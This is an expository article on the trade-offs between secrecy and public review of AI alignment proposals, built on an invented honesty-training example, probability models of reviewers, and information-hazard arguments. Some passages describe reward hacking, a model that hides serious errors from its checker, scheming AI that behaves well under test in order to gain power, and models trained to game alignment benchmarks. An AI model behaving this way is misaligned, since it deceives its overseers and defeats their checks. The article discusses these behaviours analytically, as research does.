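# Secrecy and public review of proposed solutions to AI alignment

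## What is at stake in publishing an alignment idea

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. An alignment proposal is a method, theory or design meant to achieve this. Anyone who has one must decide who gets to see it. Computer scientists normally publish their work, which lets others find mistakes in it. But an alignment proposal can also help people build more powerful AI systems, including people who care little about safety.

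Suppose a researcher has a new way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots. After each answer, the model must briefly explain how it reached the answer and which parts are doubtful. A second program, the checker, scores the explanation for accuracy, and the researcher uses that score to train the model. In her tests, the model makes far fewer false statements. It also matches its earlier scores in mathematics and programming with a third less training, which she did not expect and cannot explain. So far she has tried the method on one small model.

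The case and its numbers are invented, but both parts of it have precedents. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to produce a second output, separate from its main answer, that reports any cheating or broken instructions. Training rewards this "confession" only for honesty, so an honest admission raises the reward. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the other part, the gain in performance. OpenAI trained one scoring program on final answers to mathematics problems and another on each step of the reasoning, then generated many solutions per problem and kept the one that each program ranked highest. The step-by-step scorer picked correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. OpenAI also presented the method as good for alignment, because it rewards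 reasoning that people endorse, and released the full dataset.

A post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objected that the experiments were about capabilities and supported the safety benefit only by analogy. The invented researcher is open to the same objection, since she can easily measure her faster training but not her model's honesty.

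### Why one idea can serve both purposes

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, safely or not. A model that could give sound medical advice but flatters the patient instead has the capability but is not aligned. Capabilities and alignment are much harder to separate in a training method than in a definition. In the running example, a score for a detailed account may give the training process more information than a bare "right" or "wrong" would. If so, that extra information could account for both the honesty and the speed.

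Some ideas make a system more reliable without making it more powerful. In *2018 update our new research directions*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, Soares (2018) gave the example of interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries a single, slightly inaccurate number through a calculation, while interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes nothing faster, so its discoverer could publish it without worry. Probability theory, his contrasting example, can't recognize cats in photographs by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it, yet it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new insight about alignment would resemble.

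Capability spillover is progress in capabilities that results from published alignment work. It can happen without anyone copying a method. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan considered how a finding about what happens inside neural networks might improve a model directly, give someone else an idea, or shorten the trial and error by which engineers improve their systems. They suspected that the usefulness of interpretability tools for capabilities grows roughly in proportion to their usefulness for alignment. If they are right, the fact that weak tools are harmless is poor evidence that strong ones will be.

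Safety methods often make a system somewhat worse at its job, a drawback that researchers call an alignment tax or safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of adding synthetic text to a model's training data, notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when this tax is low, counting both lost capability and the difficulty of implementation. The researcher's method has a negative tax, so companies would want it even if they cared nothing for honesty. That makes adoption more likely, but it is also the main reason to hesitate before publishing the method.

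Nor is the tax a fixed quantity. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared successive sizes of model within several families and divided the change in a truthfulness score by the change in a reasoning score. The ratio, γ, fitted the formula

γ = γ₀ · log₁₀(N / N꜀)

where N is the size of the model, N꜀ a critical size and γ₀ a slope. Below N꜀ the ratio is negative, so gains in reasoning come with losses in truthfulness. At N꜀ it is zero, and in a model ten times that size each point gained in reasoning comes with γ₀ points of truthfulness. Both N꜀ and γ₀ depend on how developers train the model. The formula describes what happens as models grow, not what a new training method does, but it is a reason to distrust any forecast for large models that rests on one small one.

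It is also unclear what such truthfulness scores measure. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of dozens of chat models, found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capabilities. It treats a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark largely measures capability, though a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The researcher's model may make fewer false statements simply because it knows more. She could compare it with a conventionally trained model of equal ability. If the difference in false statements vanished, she would have found only a way to speed up training.

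### Four kinds of proposal

How much a proposal gains from outside readers depends on how they can check it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be checked, in order to judge work done by AI systems. Some research aims to improve a numerical score, and some can be tested by experiment or formal proof. For the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, the available check is "just thinking about it". The same considerations apply to human work, and it helps to separate theorems, training methods, measuring tools and conceptual arguments when deciding what to publish.

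Under an alignment theorem, any system that meets certain conditions will behave in a certain way. A competent reader can check the proof without computing power or access to a model. The proof doesn't show whether any system people will build meets those conditions, and this is usually the theorem's weak point.

To test a training method, reviewers train a model with it, which requires computing power and the recipe. A team interested only in capabilities would also want that recipe. A thorough review of this kind of proposal therefore requires almost full disclosure.

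Measuring tools, including benchmarks, lie detectors and most interpretability techniques, are meant to reveal what a model is doing or is disposed to do. Reviewers can test a tool on cases where they already know the answer, such as a model deliberately given a hidden objective. The results can be hard to reconcile. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because of their methods.

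Publication can also make measuring tools less reliable. Once developers know a test, they can train models to pass it, so Hobbhahn and Chan suggest keeping some tests in reserve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks whose results the companies report.

Conceptual arguments concern questions that nobody can yet test, such as whether a safety plan would still work on systems far more capable than today's. Carlsmith considers humanity's record in fields that rely on such arguments, such as philosophy and futurism, much weaker than its record in the sciences. Some of these questions become testable later. For example, researchers once discussed deception by AI systems almost entirely in theory, but they began to run experiments on it as models improved.

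Real proposals mix these kinds. The researcher's idea is a training method, but it includes a measuring tool (the checker), and her confidence in it rests on the conceptual argument that a model trained to report accurately on matters the checker can verify will also report accurately on matters the checker cannot verify. Replicating her experiment would test the method on similar models but provide little evidence for the conceptual argument.

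### How a wrong proposal can look right

Training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, and the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that a model can learn to produce an answer that only "looks good" to the program that scores it, because a truly good answer may be harder to find. In the running example, the checker rewards accounts that appear accurate. If small, plausible admissions score well and serious errors are hard for the checker to detect, training may produce a model that admits small faults fluently, leaves out large ones, and still passes every test that relies on the checker.

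A sound checker would not remove the difficulty altogether, since a system can meet its training target while ending up with aims that merely correlated with that target. Soares compares this to evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced humans clever enough to invent birth control. More troublingly, an AI system might hide its aims to gain power, which researchers call scheming. Such a system would have a reason to behave well in tests, so testers could learn little from its good behaviour.

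With most products, errors come to light in use and the maker corrects them. But alignment proposals are often meant for systems more capable than any available for testing. A flaw may appear only after people have given the system authority, or when they can no longer take it back. Until then, a badly mistaken proposal could have as clean a record as a sound one.

### Degrees of disclosure

Between silence and publication there are several intermediate arrangements.

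| Degree | Who sees the proposal | Who can find a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Author only | The researcher | The researcher |
| Trusted circle | A few chosen people who promise not to pass it on | Those few, who may share the author's assumptions |
| Several organisations | Selected staff at companies, institutes or agencies | Specialists with other models and other habits of thought |
| Delayed publication | Chosen readers at first, everyone later | A few at first, then anyone |
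| Full publication | Anyone | Anyone |

The trusted circle and the group of organisations both use closed review, in which selected people examine the material and agree to keep it confidential. In public review, anyone can examine the whole proposal, and the objections are published. Delaying publication combines the two. The best-developed form of delay is coordinated disclosure in computer security, where those who can fix a flaw are told first and the public is told after an agreed or fixed period.

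Organisations set different limits on who may see information. The internal *Information Hazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI company, distinguishes "secret" information, which is for named individuals only, from "private" information, which staff may share with a loosely defined group. Cotra reports that rival AI companies have found it very difficult to exchange evidence privately, for social and legal reasons, and that they learn about each other's work mainly from publications.

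Full publication also comes in degrees. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that a post on a specialist forum reaches a fairly small readership, many of whom care about alignment, while a conference paper reaches a larger and more mixed one. A post that spreads on social media can reach a wide audience directly. Researchers can publish a private idea later, but they cannot make it private again.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses with approval an arrangement more open than ordinary publication. Roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, and anyone could run any experiment that one researcher can run. Most published work is far from this. An author also chooses how much to reveal at each degree of openness. The researcher could announce her honesty results but withhold the training recipe, or publish her tests and ask others to try them on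 their own models. Partial disclosure lowers the risk of spillover, but readers cannot check a withheld recipe for errors.

### Motives for withholding

Danger is the reason for secrecy particular to this field. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, here mainly information that speeds up dangerous AI. If the researcher's method does nothing, publishing it endangers nobody. If it both makes models honest and speeds up learning, readers gain a safety method and a faster way to train. It may also speed up learning without making models honest. Publication would then spread only the harmful part, while secrecy could leave her and a few colleagues trusting a method that does not work. She cannot know which case she is in until someone has checked the method, so she has to decide who may check it before she has the facts that should settle that decision.

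A company that can train models with a third less effort has little commercial reason to tell its rivals how, and some companies hold back papers under embargo. Cotra counts the loss of extremely valuable intellectual property among the main obstacles to total transparency.

Secrecy can also help researchers concentrate, since writing for outsiders takes time and thinking about how they will react takes attention. Soares adds that colleagues held back from whole lines of thought when they had not worked out whether the results would be safe to share, and that they reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. In this case, concerns about danger and concentration overlap, because the fear of spreading a hazard distracted the researchers.

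People also keep quiet because they might be wrong. *Toward a Taxonomy*, an unclassified paper on kinds of secrets hosted by the US Department of Defense, says that secrecy from embarrassment often rests on "a seriously inaccurate assessment of likely outcomes", whereas secrets kept for control usually rest on something more tangible. Secrecy about alignment doesn't fit this contrast well, because its purpose is control but the harm it guards against is an estimate about future technology. An author who would rather avoid criticism can easily make that estimate too high. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, because they would need to see the secret material to do so.

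### The main positions and the evidence

Some researchers would publish by default. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that he mostly wants to go "full steam ahead" on doing and publishing work in that field, though he still asks whether a particular result would directly help capabilities researchers. Cotra similarly wants outside investigators to publish as much evidence about risk as they can.

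Others would withhold results by default. MIRI has done this since 2018 under a policy it calls "nondisclosed-by-default", which keeps results internal unless someone makes a case for releasing them. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves favour deciding case by case. They would share work with everyone if it has low potential to advance AI capabilities, but start with a small number of trusted people and organisations if that potential is high.

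When MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios, for *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, that the step was useful if only because it "generates data" on the consequences. Such data are still scarce, and much of the evidence is indirect. Formal models can show which assumptions favour secrecy. One describes the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many people can release something, so the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. Experiments can measure how well reviewers find errors and how training on writing about AI safety affects models. Cryptography offers a long record of secret and public designs, though failure is more clearly defined for a cipher than for an honest model. Figures on software flaws show how often a second party independently finds the same flaw. If alignment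 ideas are also rediscovered quickly, withholding one gains little time. The history of alignment research and the practice of AI companies are more directly relevant, but they offer few cases, and the proposals that stayed secret are the hardest to assess.

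## Arguments and models for withholding and for publishing

Simple formulas can make the arguments for publishing and for withholding more precise, and show which numbers they depend on.

### What a lack of objections shows

Let f be the probability that a proposal has a serious flaw. Each of n reviewers examines it independently and, if there is a flaw, finds it with probability d. Suppose for now that nobody objects to a sound proposal. All n reviewers then miss a real flaw with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. If no one objects, the probability P that the proposal is still flawed is

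P = f(1 − d)ⁿ / (1 − f + f(1 − d)ⁿ)

The numerator is the chance that the proposal is flawed and everyone missed the flaw. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the proposal is sound.

Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher's honesty method has a 90% chance of containing a serious mistake (f = 0.9) and that each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding it (d = 0.1). If three colleagues review the method and none finds a mistake, the chance that it contains one only falls from 90% to 87%. If thirty reviewers find nothing, the chance falls to 28%, and she would need 49 to get it below 5%.

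Better reviewers can make up for smaller numbers. Five people who each find half of all flaws would leave a probability of 22%, which is lower than with thirty weaker reviewers. The formula is therefore not an argument for public review as such, and a small closed review can do better if the author knows whom to ask.

Silence after publication is also weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because it may only mean that few people read the work. If each of thirty readers has a one-in-three probability of studying the proposal closely enough to have that 10% chance, P is 76% instead of 28%. False objections weaken the evidence too. If reviewers objected to sound proposals as often as to flawed ones, their silence would not be evidence of soundness.

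There is some evidence that publication alone doesn't bring much checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, and one person did all the coding. A paper also can't cite a replication that came after it, so the result is weak evidence of how much readers checked the papers after publication.

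The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers find flaws independently of one another. Suppose that 30% of serious flaws lie in assumptions that all the reviewers share, such as the researcher's assumption that honesty carries over to matters the checker can't verify. No reviewer will find those flaws, though each still finds any other flaw with probability 10%. If s is the share of flaws that lie in shared assumptions, the probability that a flaw survives review changes from (1 − d)ⁿ to s + (1 − s)(1 − d)ⁿ in the formula.

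| Reviewers, none of whom objects | Still flawed, independent reviewers | Still flawed, 30% of flaws in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 88% |
| 10 | 76% | 83% |
| 30 | 28% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 73% |

With the blind spot, no number of like-minded reviewers can bring the probability below 73%. After the first thirty, five more of the same kind would lower it only to 74%, while five people who don't share the assumption would lower it to 64%, even if they were no better at finding flaws in general. This difference is a stronger argument for public review than the number of reviewers, because publication can reach people the author would never have thought to ask.

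In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Bostrom speculates that outsiders who correct wishful thinking would help safety research more than capabilities research. His reason is that developers get frequent, objective feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether the systems are safe, so wishful thinking has more room to distort beliefs about safety. This speculation fits the running example.

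### The case for withholding

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorts harmful information partly by the form in which it spreads. Detailed data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, can be dangerous, but so can a general idea. A capable reader may be able to work out the rest from the idea alone, or just from knowing that something is possible. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also add to the danger by showing people where to look.

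These distinctions matter for partial disclosure. If the researcher announced that honesty training had cut her training costs by a third but kept the recipe private, other teams would learn that such a recipe exists. If she announced only the gain in honesty, she would reveal less, but readers would judge the method without knowing one of its main effects.

Bostrom's paper on openness describes another drawback: when everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers are closer together. A developer with a narrow lead can't stop for six months to finish a safety mechanism without losing that lead, and can't easily accept a mechanism that slows its system down. Bostrom considers both effects important and negative. He still thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. The honesty method doesn't meet that condition, because the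 same recipe produces both the safety technique and the faster training.

Some people who support interpretability research expect that researchers will eventually have to stop publishing parts of it. They favour openness for now because they doubt that the field is near any insight that would greatly improve capabilities, and because secrecy would hinder its growth. But if the field ever makes a real difference to safety, they expect it to find serious capability improvements first. They therefore think researchers should be ready to give up openness before their tools become powerful. They would like researchers at different organisations to form a network, share results freely within it, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

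The strictest position is that alignment researchers should stop publishing AI research altogether. Its supporters argue that almost any insight into AI helps to build it, that a safe design may be only a few changes away from an unsafe one, and that far more people are working on capabilities than on alignment. They care about whether alignment is solved before capabilities become dangerous, so they think work that speeds up both can still do harm. They give little weight to the argument that an idea is already public, since most people who could use it may not have noticed it. They admit that researchers lack good ways to share work privately, and that alignment would be harder to solve without public discussion.

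Critics of secrecy reply that if ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on alignment, and all are equally able, then moving every alignment researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities research by about 10%. If ending publication halved the pace of alignment research, the loss to alignment would be much larger than any benefit capabilities researchers had been getting from that work. This argument fails if alignment researchers sometimes produce techniques that are far more useful for capabilities than the average capabilities project, which supporters of secrecy think has already happened.

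The critics also say that general ideas about AI are plentiful, but knowledge of which ones work is scarce. They conclude that most alignment writing is harmless. By the same reasoning, the idea in the running example is more dangerous, because the researcher has an experimental result to go with it.

### When many people hold the same idea

An author who keeps an idea private can't control what others who have the same idea do with it. If ten people have it and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one will release it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is a simple case of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the problem more generally. Everyone in its model wants to release the idea only if that would be good for the world, but each person's estimate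 of its value includes an independent random error, so the highest estimate determines whether the idea is released. If release is moderately harmful (one standard deviation of the error below zero), each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one releases it is about half.

One historical example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission might produce an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later came to think he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists made the same discovery around the same time, so each of them faced a similar choice about whether to share it.

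If ten people each independently have a 10% chance of releasing a proposal, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. Likewise, if ten reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 65%. Every added reader raises both the chance of catching a mistake and the chance of a leak. Closed review is attractive when each reader is more likely to find a flaw than to leak the proposal. If each of the ten had only a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of any leak would be about 10%. If the ten people would all make the same judgement for the same reasons, the chance of release falls from 65% to 10%, but they would also tend to miss the same mistakes.

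Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people involved should share their reasoning where they can. When they can't, because they don't know who else has the idea or because discussing it would spread the hazard, each person can imagine that everyone else is more pessimistic and ask whether release would still seem wise. In one version of the model, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate a benefit of at least 0.54 standard deviations. In a group of four, the threshold is one standard deviation. The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block publication, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

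The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that many who defied it, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, did great good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done well if people had always followed it. A comment under the post argues that people should form their own views, because agreement among people who reason differently is strong evidence, but should act on the group's views. This is hard to arrange for alignment proposals that are withheld, since people can't form independent views of something they haven't seen.

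A more practical objection is that the curse applies only to ideas that several people hold, and those ideas rarely stay secret for long. If the researcher keeps quiet but nine others each have a 10% chance of releasing the idea, there is a 39% chance that it stays secret. Her silence might still delay its release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against relying on this reasoning, because if everyone publishes on the assumption that someone else soon will, the prediction becomes self-fulfilling. They advise each researcher to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

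### How far obscurity protects an idea

Many alignment researchers need no formal secrecy, because few people would use their work if they published it. One set of rules of thumb for theoretical researchers starts from this observation and describes three situations that call for different degrees of privacy.

In the usual case, "nobody cares" about a newly published theory. Most papers attract almost no citations, and most people who cite a paper haven't tried to use its ideas. Turning a theory into working software can take months and may require further discoveries, so engineers sensibly wait for proof that an idea works. A theorist can therefore publish fairly freely as long as she has no impressive demonstration, isn't well known outside alignment, and isn't working on something that would directly improve capabilities. This holds only while she remains obscure, because people may go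 back and read her earlier work if she later becomes famous or demonstrates a related result.

Under the rule "keep it to yourself", an author whose research could improve capabilities soon should not publish it, and perhaps should tell nobody. Obscurity isn't enough, because even a handful of readers might try the idea, notice the gain and produce a demonstration that everyone sees. She needs only ordinary discretion, since a spy who read her files would be unlikely to publish them. The secrecy may last only until a limited test shows whether the idea helps.

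Planning for an "active adversary", such as a government intelligence agency, should rarely make sense. It does so only when the adversary is likely to notice the research and the research offers a very large and immediate gain with little further work.

The honesty method belongs in the middle category. It has already been demonstrated, though only on one small model. Testing it on a larger model would help settle whether it is dangerous, but a success would also be a much more persuasive demonstration. The researcher could run the test privately if she had enough computing power, but otherwise she would have to bring in someone who has it.

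One objection to relying on obscurity is that it gives no protection from the people who matter most, the pioneers working on new kinds of AI. Instead of following popular papers, a pioneer will search the obscure literature for a missing part and recognise it when it turns up, like an engineer who needs heat-resistant tiles to build the first rocket. In theory, the remedy is to work out the whole route to advanced AI privately and publish nothing that lies on it, but nobody knows how to do that. Defenders of the "nobody cares" rule have accepted that it is weaker against pioneers than against ordinary engineers.

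Obscurity can also defeat the purpose of the research, because an alignment method does no good unless someone who builds advanced AI uses it. Other researchers must be able to develop it further, and a field that offers no recognition will struggle to attract talented people. Defenders of obscurity answer that the right readers can find useful work even if it is not popular. That may well be true of theorists who already know which questions to ask, but if so, the pioneer could find the work just as easily.

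Research also accumulates. Each publication in a series may look harmless, and the author may see the danger only on finding the last idea, after publishing 95% of the necessary ones. Defenders of obscurity guess that publishing that 95% would shorten the time others need by only about 10%, and that publishing all the ideas without a demonstration would shorten it by about 20%. They compare such work to a nearly finished software library that nobody has heard of, which other programmers would rewrite from scratch. These percentages are intuitions, and much of the disagreement is over them.

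### The ratio of alignment to capabilities

Most alignment research also contributes something to capabilities, so some people propose that a researcher should publish if her work has a higher ratio of alignment progress to capability progress than the rest of current research.

A simple model shows when this would be right. Suppose that someone builds dangerous AI once the world has accumulated C units of capability progress, and that things go well only if the world has A units of alignment progress by then. Other researchers produce r units of alignment for each unit of capability. A paper contributes a units of alignment and c of capability, so others have to produce only the remaining C − c units of capability before the threshold. Total alignment progress at that point is

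a + r(C − c)

Without the paper it would be rC. The paper therefore raises the total if a − rc > 0, or equivalently if a/c > r. If r is 0.2, a paper that adds three units of alignment and ten of capability passes the test, because its ratio is 0.3.

The model assumes that progress comes in interchangeable units, so that a theorem about AI goals can make up for a missing measuring tool. It also assumes that the author has a good idea of r but doesn't know exactly how much progress the thresholds A and C require. If she knew the thresholds and was unsure about r, she should instead publish if her paper's ratio a/c is greater than the required ratio A/C. With a required ratio of 0.5, the same paper would fail. Someone who thought that only an unforeseen breakthrough could save the situation might want to slow all research to leave more time for one.

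For these reasons, some alignment researchers don't consider the ratio rule sufficient by itself. If the average ratio is poor, a paper can exceed it and still leave the world far short of what it needs. The rule seems more useful for choosing between two projects than for deciding whether to publish either one.

### Partial solutions that look complete

The ratio rule also leaves out how people interpret a proposal. A method could solve a large part of alignment and do nothing for capabilities, giving it the best possible ratio, yet still be incomplete. For example, it might give an AI system the right training objective but do nothing to prevent scheming. If companies mistook the method for a complete solution, they might build a powerful system sooner. An author who expected this might reasonably keep the method private or share it cautiously.

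The researcher can publish the method's flaws along with the method, which works if readers take the flaws seriously. A company that already considers deception by AI systems far-fetched is unlikely to change its plans because of a paragraph about it in the paper's limitations section.

Another reply is that if companies intend to build powerful AI whether or not anyone has made it safe, a partial solution can only improve the result. The case for withholding requires at least one developer who would wait for a solution but could be misled by a bad one. That developer wouldn't have to think the method is perfect, only that the present system isn't dangerous yet and that the partial method will do for now.

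People who favour publication also question how secrecy could lead to success, since an author who publishes no partial solutions is betting that she can produce a complete one without criticism or collaboration. One middle course is to show the work to perhaps five or twenty people first. This makes most sense when the author is very unsure how much the method helps capabilities, or is confident that it solves only a narrow problem and expects others to overrate it.

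### When publication helps defence more than attack

Shevlane and Dafoe consider deliberate misuse, asking whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. In an appendix they suggest extending the framework to accidental harm, with careless developers in place of attackers, and this version is closer to the alignment problem.

Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. It changes little for people who would have made the discovery anyway or who can't use it. How much defenders gain depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can spread. The table applies these considerations to the running example.

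| Consideration | Favours publication if | The honesty method |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Careless developers would soon find it themselves | Unknown |
| Ability to use it | Using it takes rare skills or resources | A training recipe may be easy for a well-equipped company to adopt |
| Value to defenders | Safety researchers would otherwise lack it | Other companies' safety teams could test and improve it |
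| Existence of a remedy | Someone can fix the problem that publication reveals | Reviewers might repair the checker, but they can't undo faster training |
| Spread of the remedy | One party can quickly install it everywhere | Each developer would have to retrain its models |

Software vulnerabilities do well on most of these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of computers. At the other extreme, publishing in the 1960s how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone shelter from them. Locks fall in between. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

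Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. One of their reasons is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as recognising people by their voices. This reason is weaker for alignment, where the fault is in the technology and its developers may be able to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that in such cases researchers could delay publication until they had fixed the fault. For the honesty method, researchers would need to repair the checker first. Delay wouldn't help with the faster training, which does exactly what its users want.

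Their framework also distinguishes kinds of disclosure. A new insight mainly helps experts, who can write the code themselves. Finished code helps less skilled teams, and trained models help those without much computing power. The researcher could therefore limit who benefits by choosing what to release.

### What secrecy does to the people who keep it

The models so far treat a reviewer's ability to find mistakes as fixed. The engineer Kantrowitz (1989) argued in *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay on military technology, that secrecy gradually weakens this ability. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the argument tends to become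 a political struggle inside the organisation, even if everyone uses technical language.

The reviewer formula can express part of this. A flaw comes to light only if someone finds and reports it. Suppose that five colleagues would each find the researcher's mistake half the time, but having found it, would risk saying so only one time in five. Each then has a 10% chance of reporting the mistake. If nobody objects, the probability that the method is still flawed is 84%, compared with 22% if they spoke freely.

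Kantrowitz expected the damage from secrecy to grow with time, as people learn from one another that they can use it to advance themselves or hide failure. That would explain why a new wartime organisation could work well in secret, since its staff would bring habits of openness with them. He concluded that secrecy could be an effective tactic in a crisis but was a poor policy for a long rivalry. He also proposed running open research programmes alongside secret ones, with no information passing between them. In alignment, outside researchers might publicly study how honesty training fails in general, without access to any company's training recipe.

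The essay gives few cases in support, and Kantrowitz acknowledged that researchers, including himself, are biased towards openness. Private companies develop many successful products in secret, but they lose customers to competitors when their products fail, and an untested safety method may face no similar check. Some government bodies have worked in secret for decades without obvious decline, but this is also weak evidence because nobody knows how well they would have done in the open. Policy should depend on whether the harm from secrecy keeps growing or stays roughly constant. If it stays constant, large enough benefits could justify secrecy indefinitely.

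Openness can also discourage criticism. Bostrom's paper on information hazards, which cites Kantrowitz's essay, describes a study of the committee that sets US interest rates. After the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members seemed to voice less dissent, and the quality of debate appeared to fall. This is a reason to let reviewers talk in private, even when the proposal is public.

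### A break-even condition for the running example

The researcher can now compare two options, which are to publish the honesty method or to show it only to a trusted circle. Publication is better if

f(q₁ − q₀)L + (1 − f)B > smH + f(1 − q₁)R

The left side contains the benefits of publishing and the right side its costs.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Probability that the method has a serious flaw |
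| q₀, q₁ | Probability that closed review (q₀) or public review (q₁) finds the flaw, if there is one |
| L | Harm if her own circle relies on a flawed method |
| B | Benefit of wider use if the method is sound |
| s | Probability that the faster training also works on large models |
| m | Months by which publication brings that gain forward for other developers |
| H | Harm from each such month |
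| R | Extra harm if outside developers rely on a published method whose flaw nobody has found |

Any estimate of m must account for leaks and independent rediscovery. If other developers would have had the same idea within two months, m can't be more than two.

Suppose again that f is 0.9, and that three colleagues would check the method in closed review or thirty reviewers in public review, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw. Closed review then finds it with probability 27% and public review with probability 96%. Let L be 100 units of harm, B 50, H 20 and R 200, and let s be 0.5. All these values are invented. The left side comes to about 67, and the last term on the right to about 8. Publishing is then better if it brings faster training forward by less than about six months.

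If 30% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, the left side falls to 48 and the last term rises to 59. Publishing then does more harm than good even if it doesn't speed up capabilities at all, because many more developers would rely on a method whose flaw thirty reviewers had failed to find. If clear warnings persuaded most of those developers to be careful, so that R was 50 instead of 200, publishing would again be better, as long as it brought faster training forward by less than about three months.

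Experiments could estimate q₀ and q₁ by planting known flaws in proposals and counting how many each kind of review finds, as long as the planted flaws include mistaken assumptions that experts tend to share. Records of independent rediscovery and capability spillover can help estimate m, and tests on larger models can help estimate s. The history of alignment proposals that later failed gives some idea of f. R depends partly on how readily AI companies would rely on a method in which nobody has yet found a flaw, and their conduct gives some evidence of that. L, B and H depend largely on how dangerous advanced AI turns out to be, so people who disagree about that danger can agree on all the other numbers and still reach opposite decisions.

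## Experiments on reviewers and on models trained on safety writing

The reviewer formula depends on d, the probability that one reviewer finds a given flaw. Researchers can measure something close to d by planting errors in a manuscript, sending it out for review and counting how many the reviewers report. Other experiments examine a possible harm of publishing that the formulas leave out. Writing about dangerous AI may end up in the training data of later models and change how they behave.

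### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the paper's authorship from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they found. The result for signing is relevant to public review because critics of a published proposal usually put their names to their objections.

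*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial that also tested whether training helps. It involved 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on academic publishing, gives the main figures. The three papers each contained nine major errors and five minor ones, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one. On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the major errors in a paper, or 29% to 33%.

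Reviewers may notice more than they report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one person described unknowingly reviewing a BMJ test paper with eight planted errors. The reviewer recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look further if the editors wanted more. If scored by the number of errors reported, that reviewer would have missed at least five.

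A low detection rate does little harm when a paper has many errors. A reviewer who has a 25% chance of finding each of eight errors, independently, will find at least one of them 90% of the time, which may be enough to reject the paper. But an alignment proposal may have only one serious flaw. If the honesty method fails only because honesty doesn't carry over to matters the checker can't verify, a reviewer who misses that flaw has no other serious flaw to find.

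### AI systems as reviewers

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ranked eleven AI reviewers, counting different settings of the same model separately. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Running the same model three times revealed no new errors, but the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial tools brought the total to 93.

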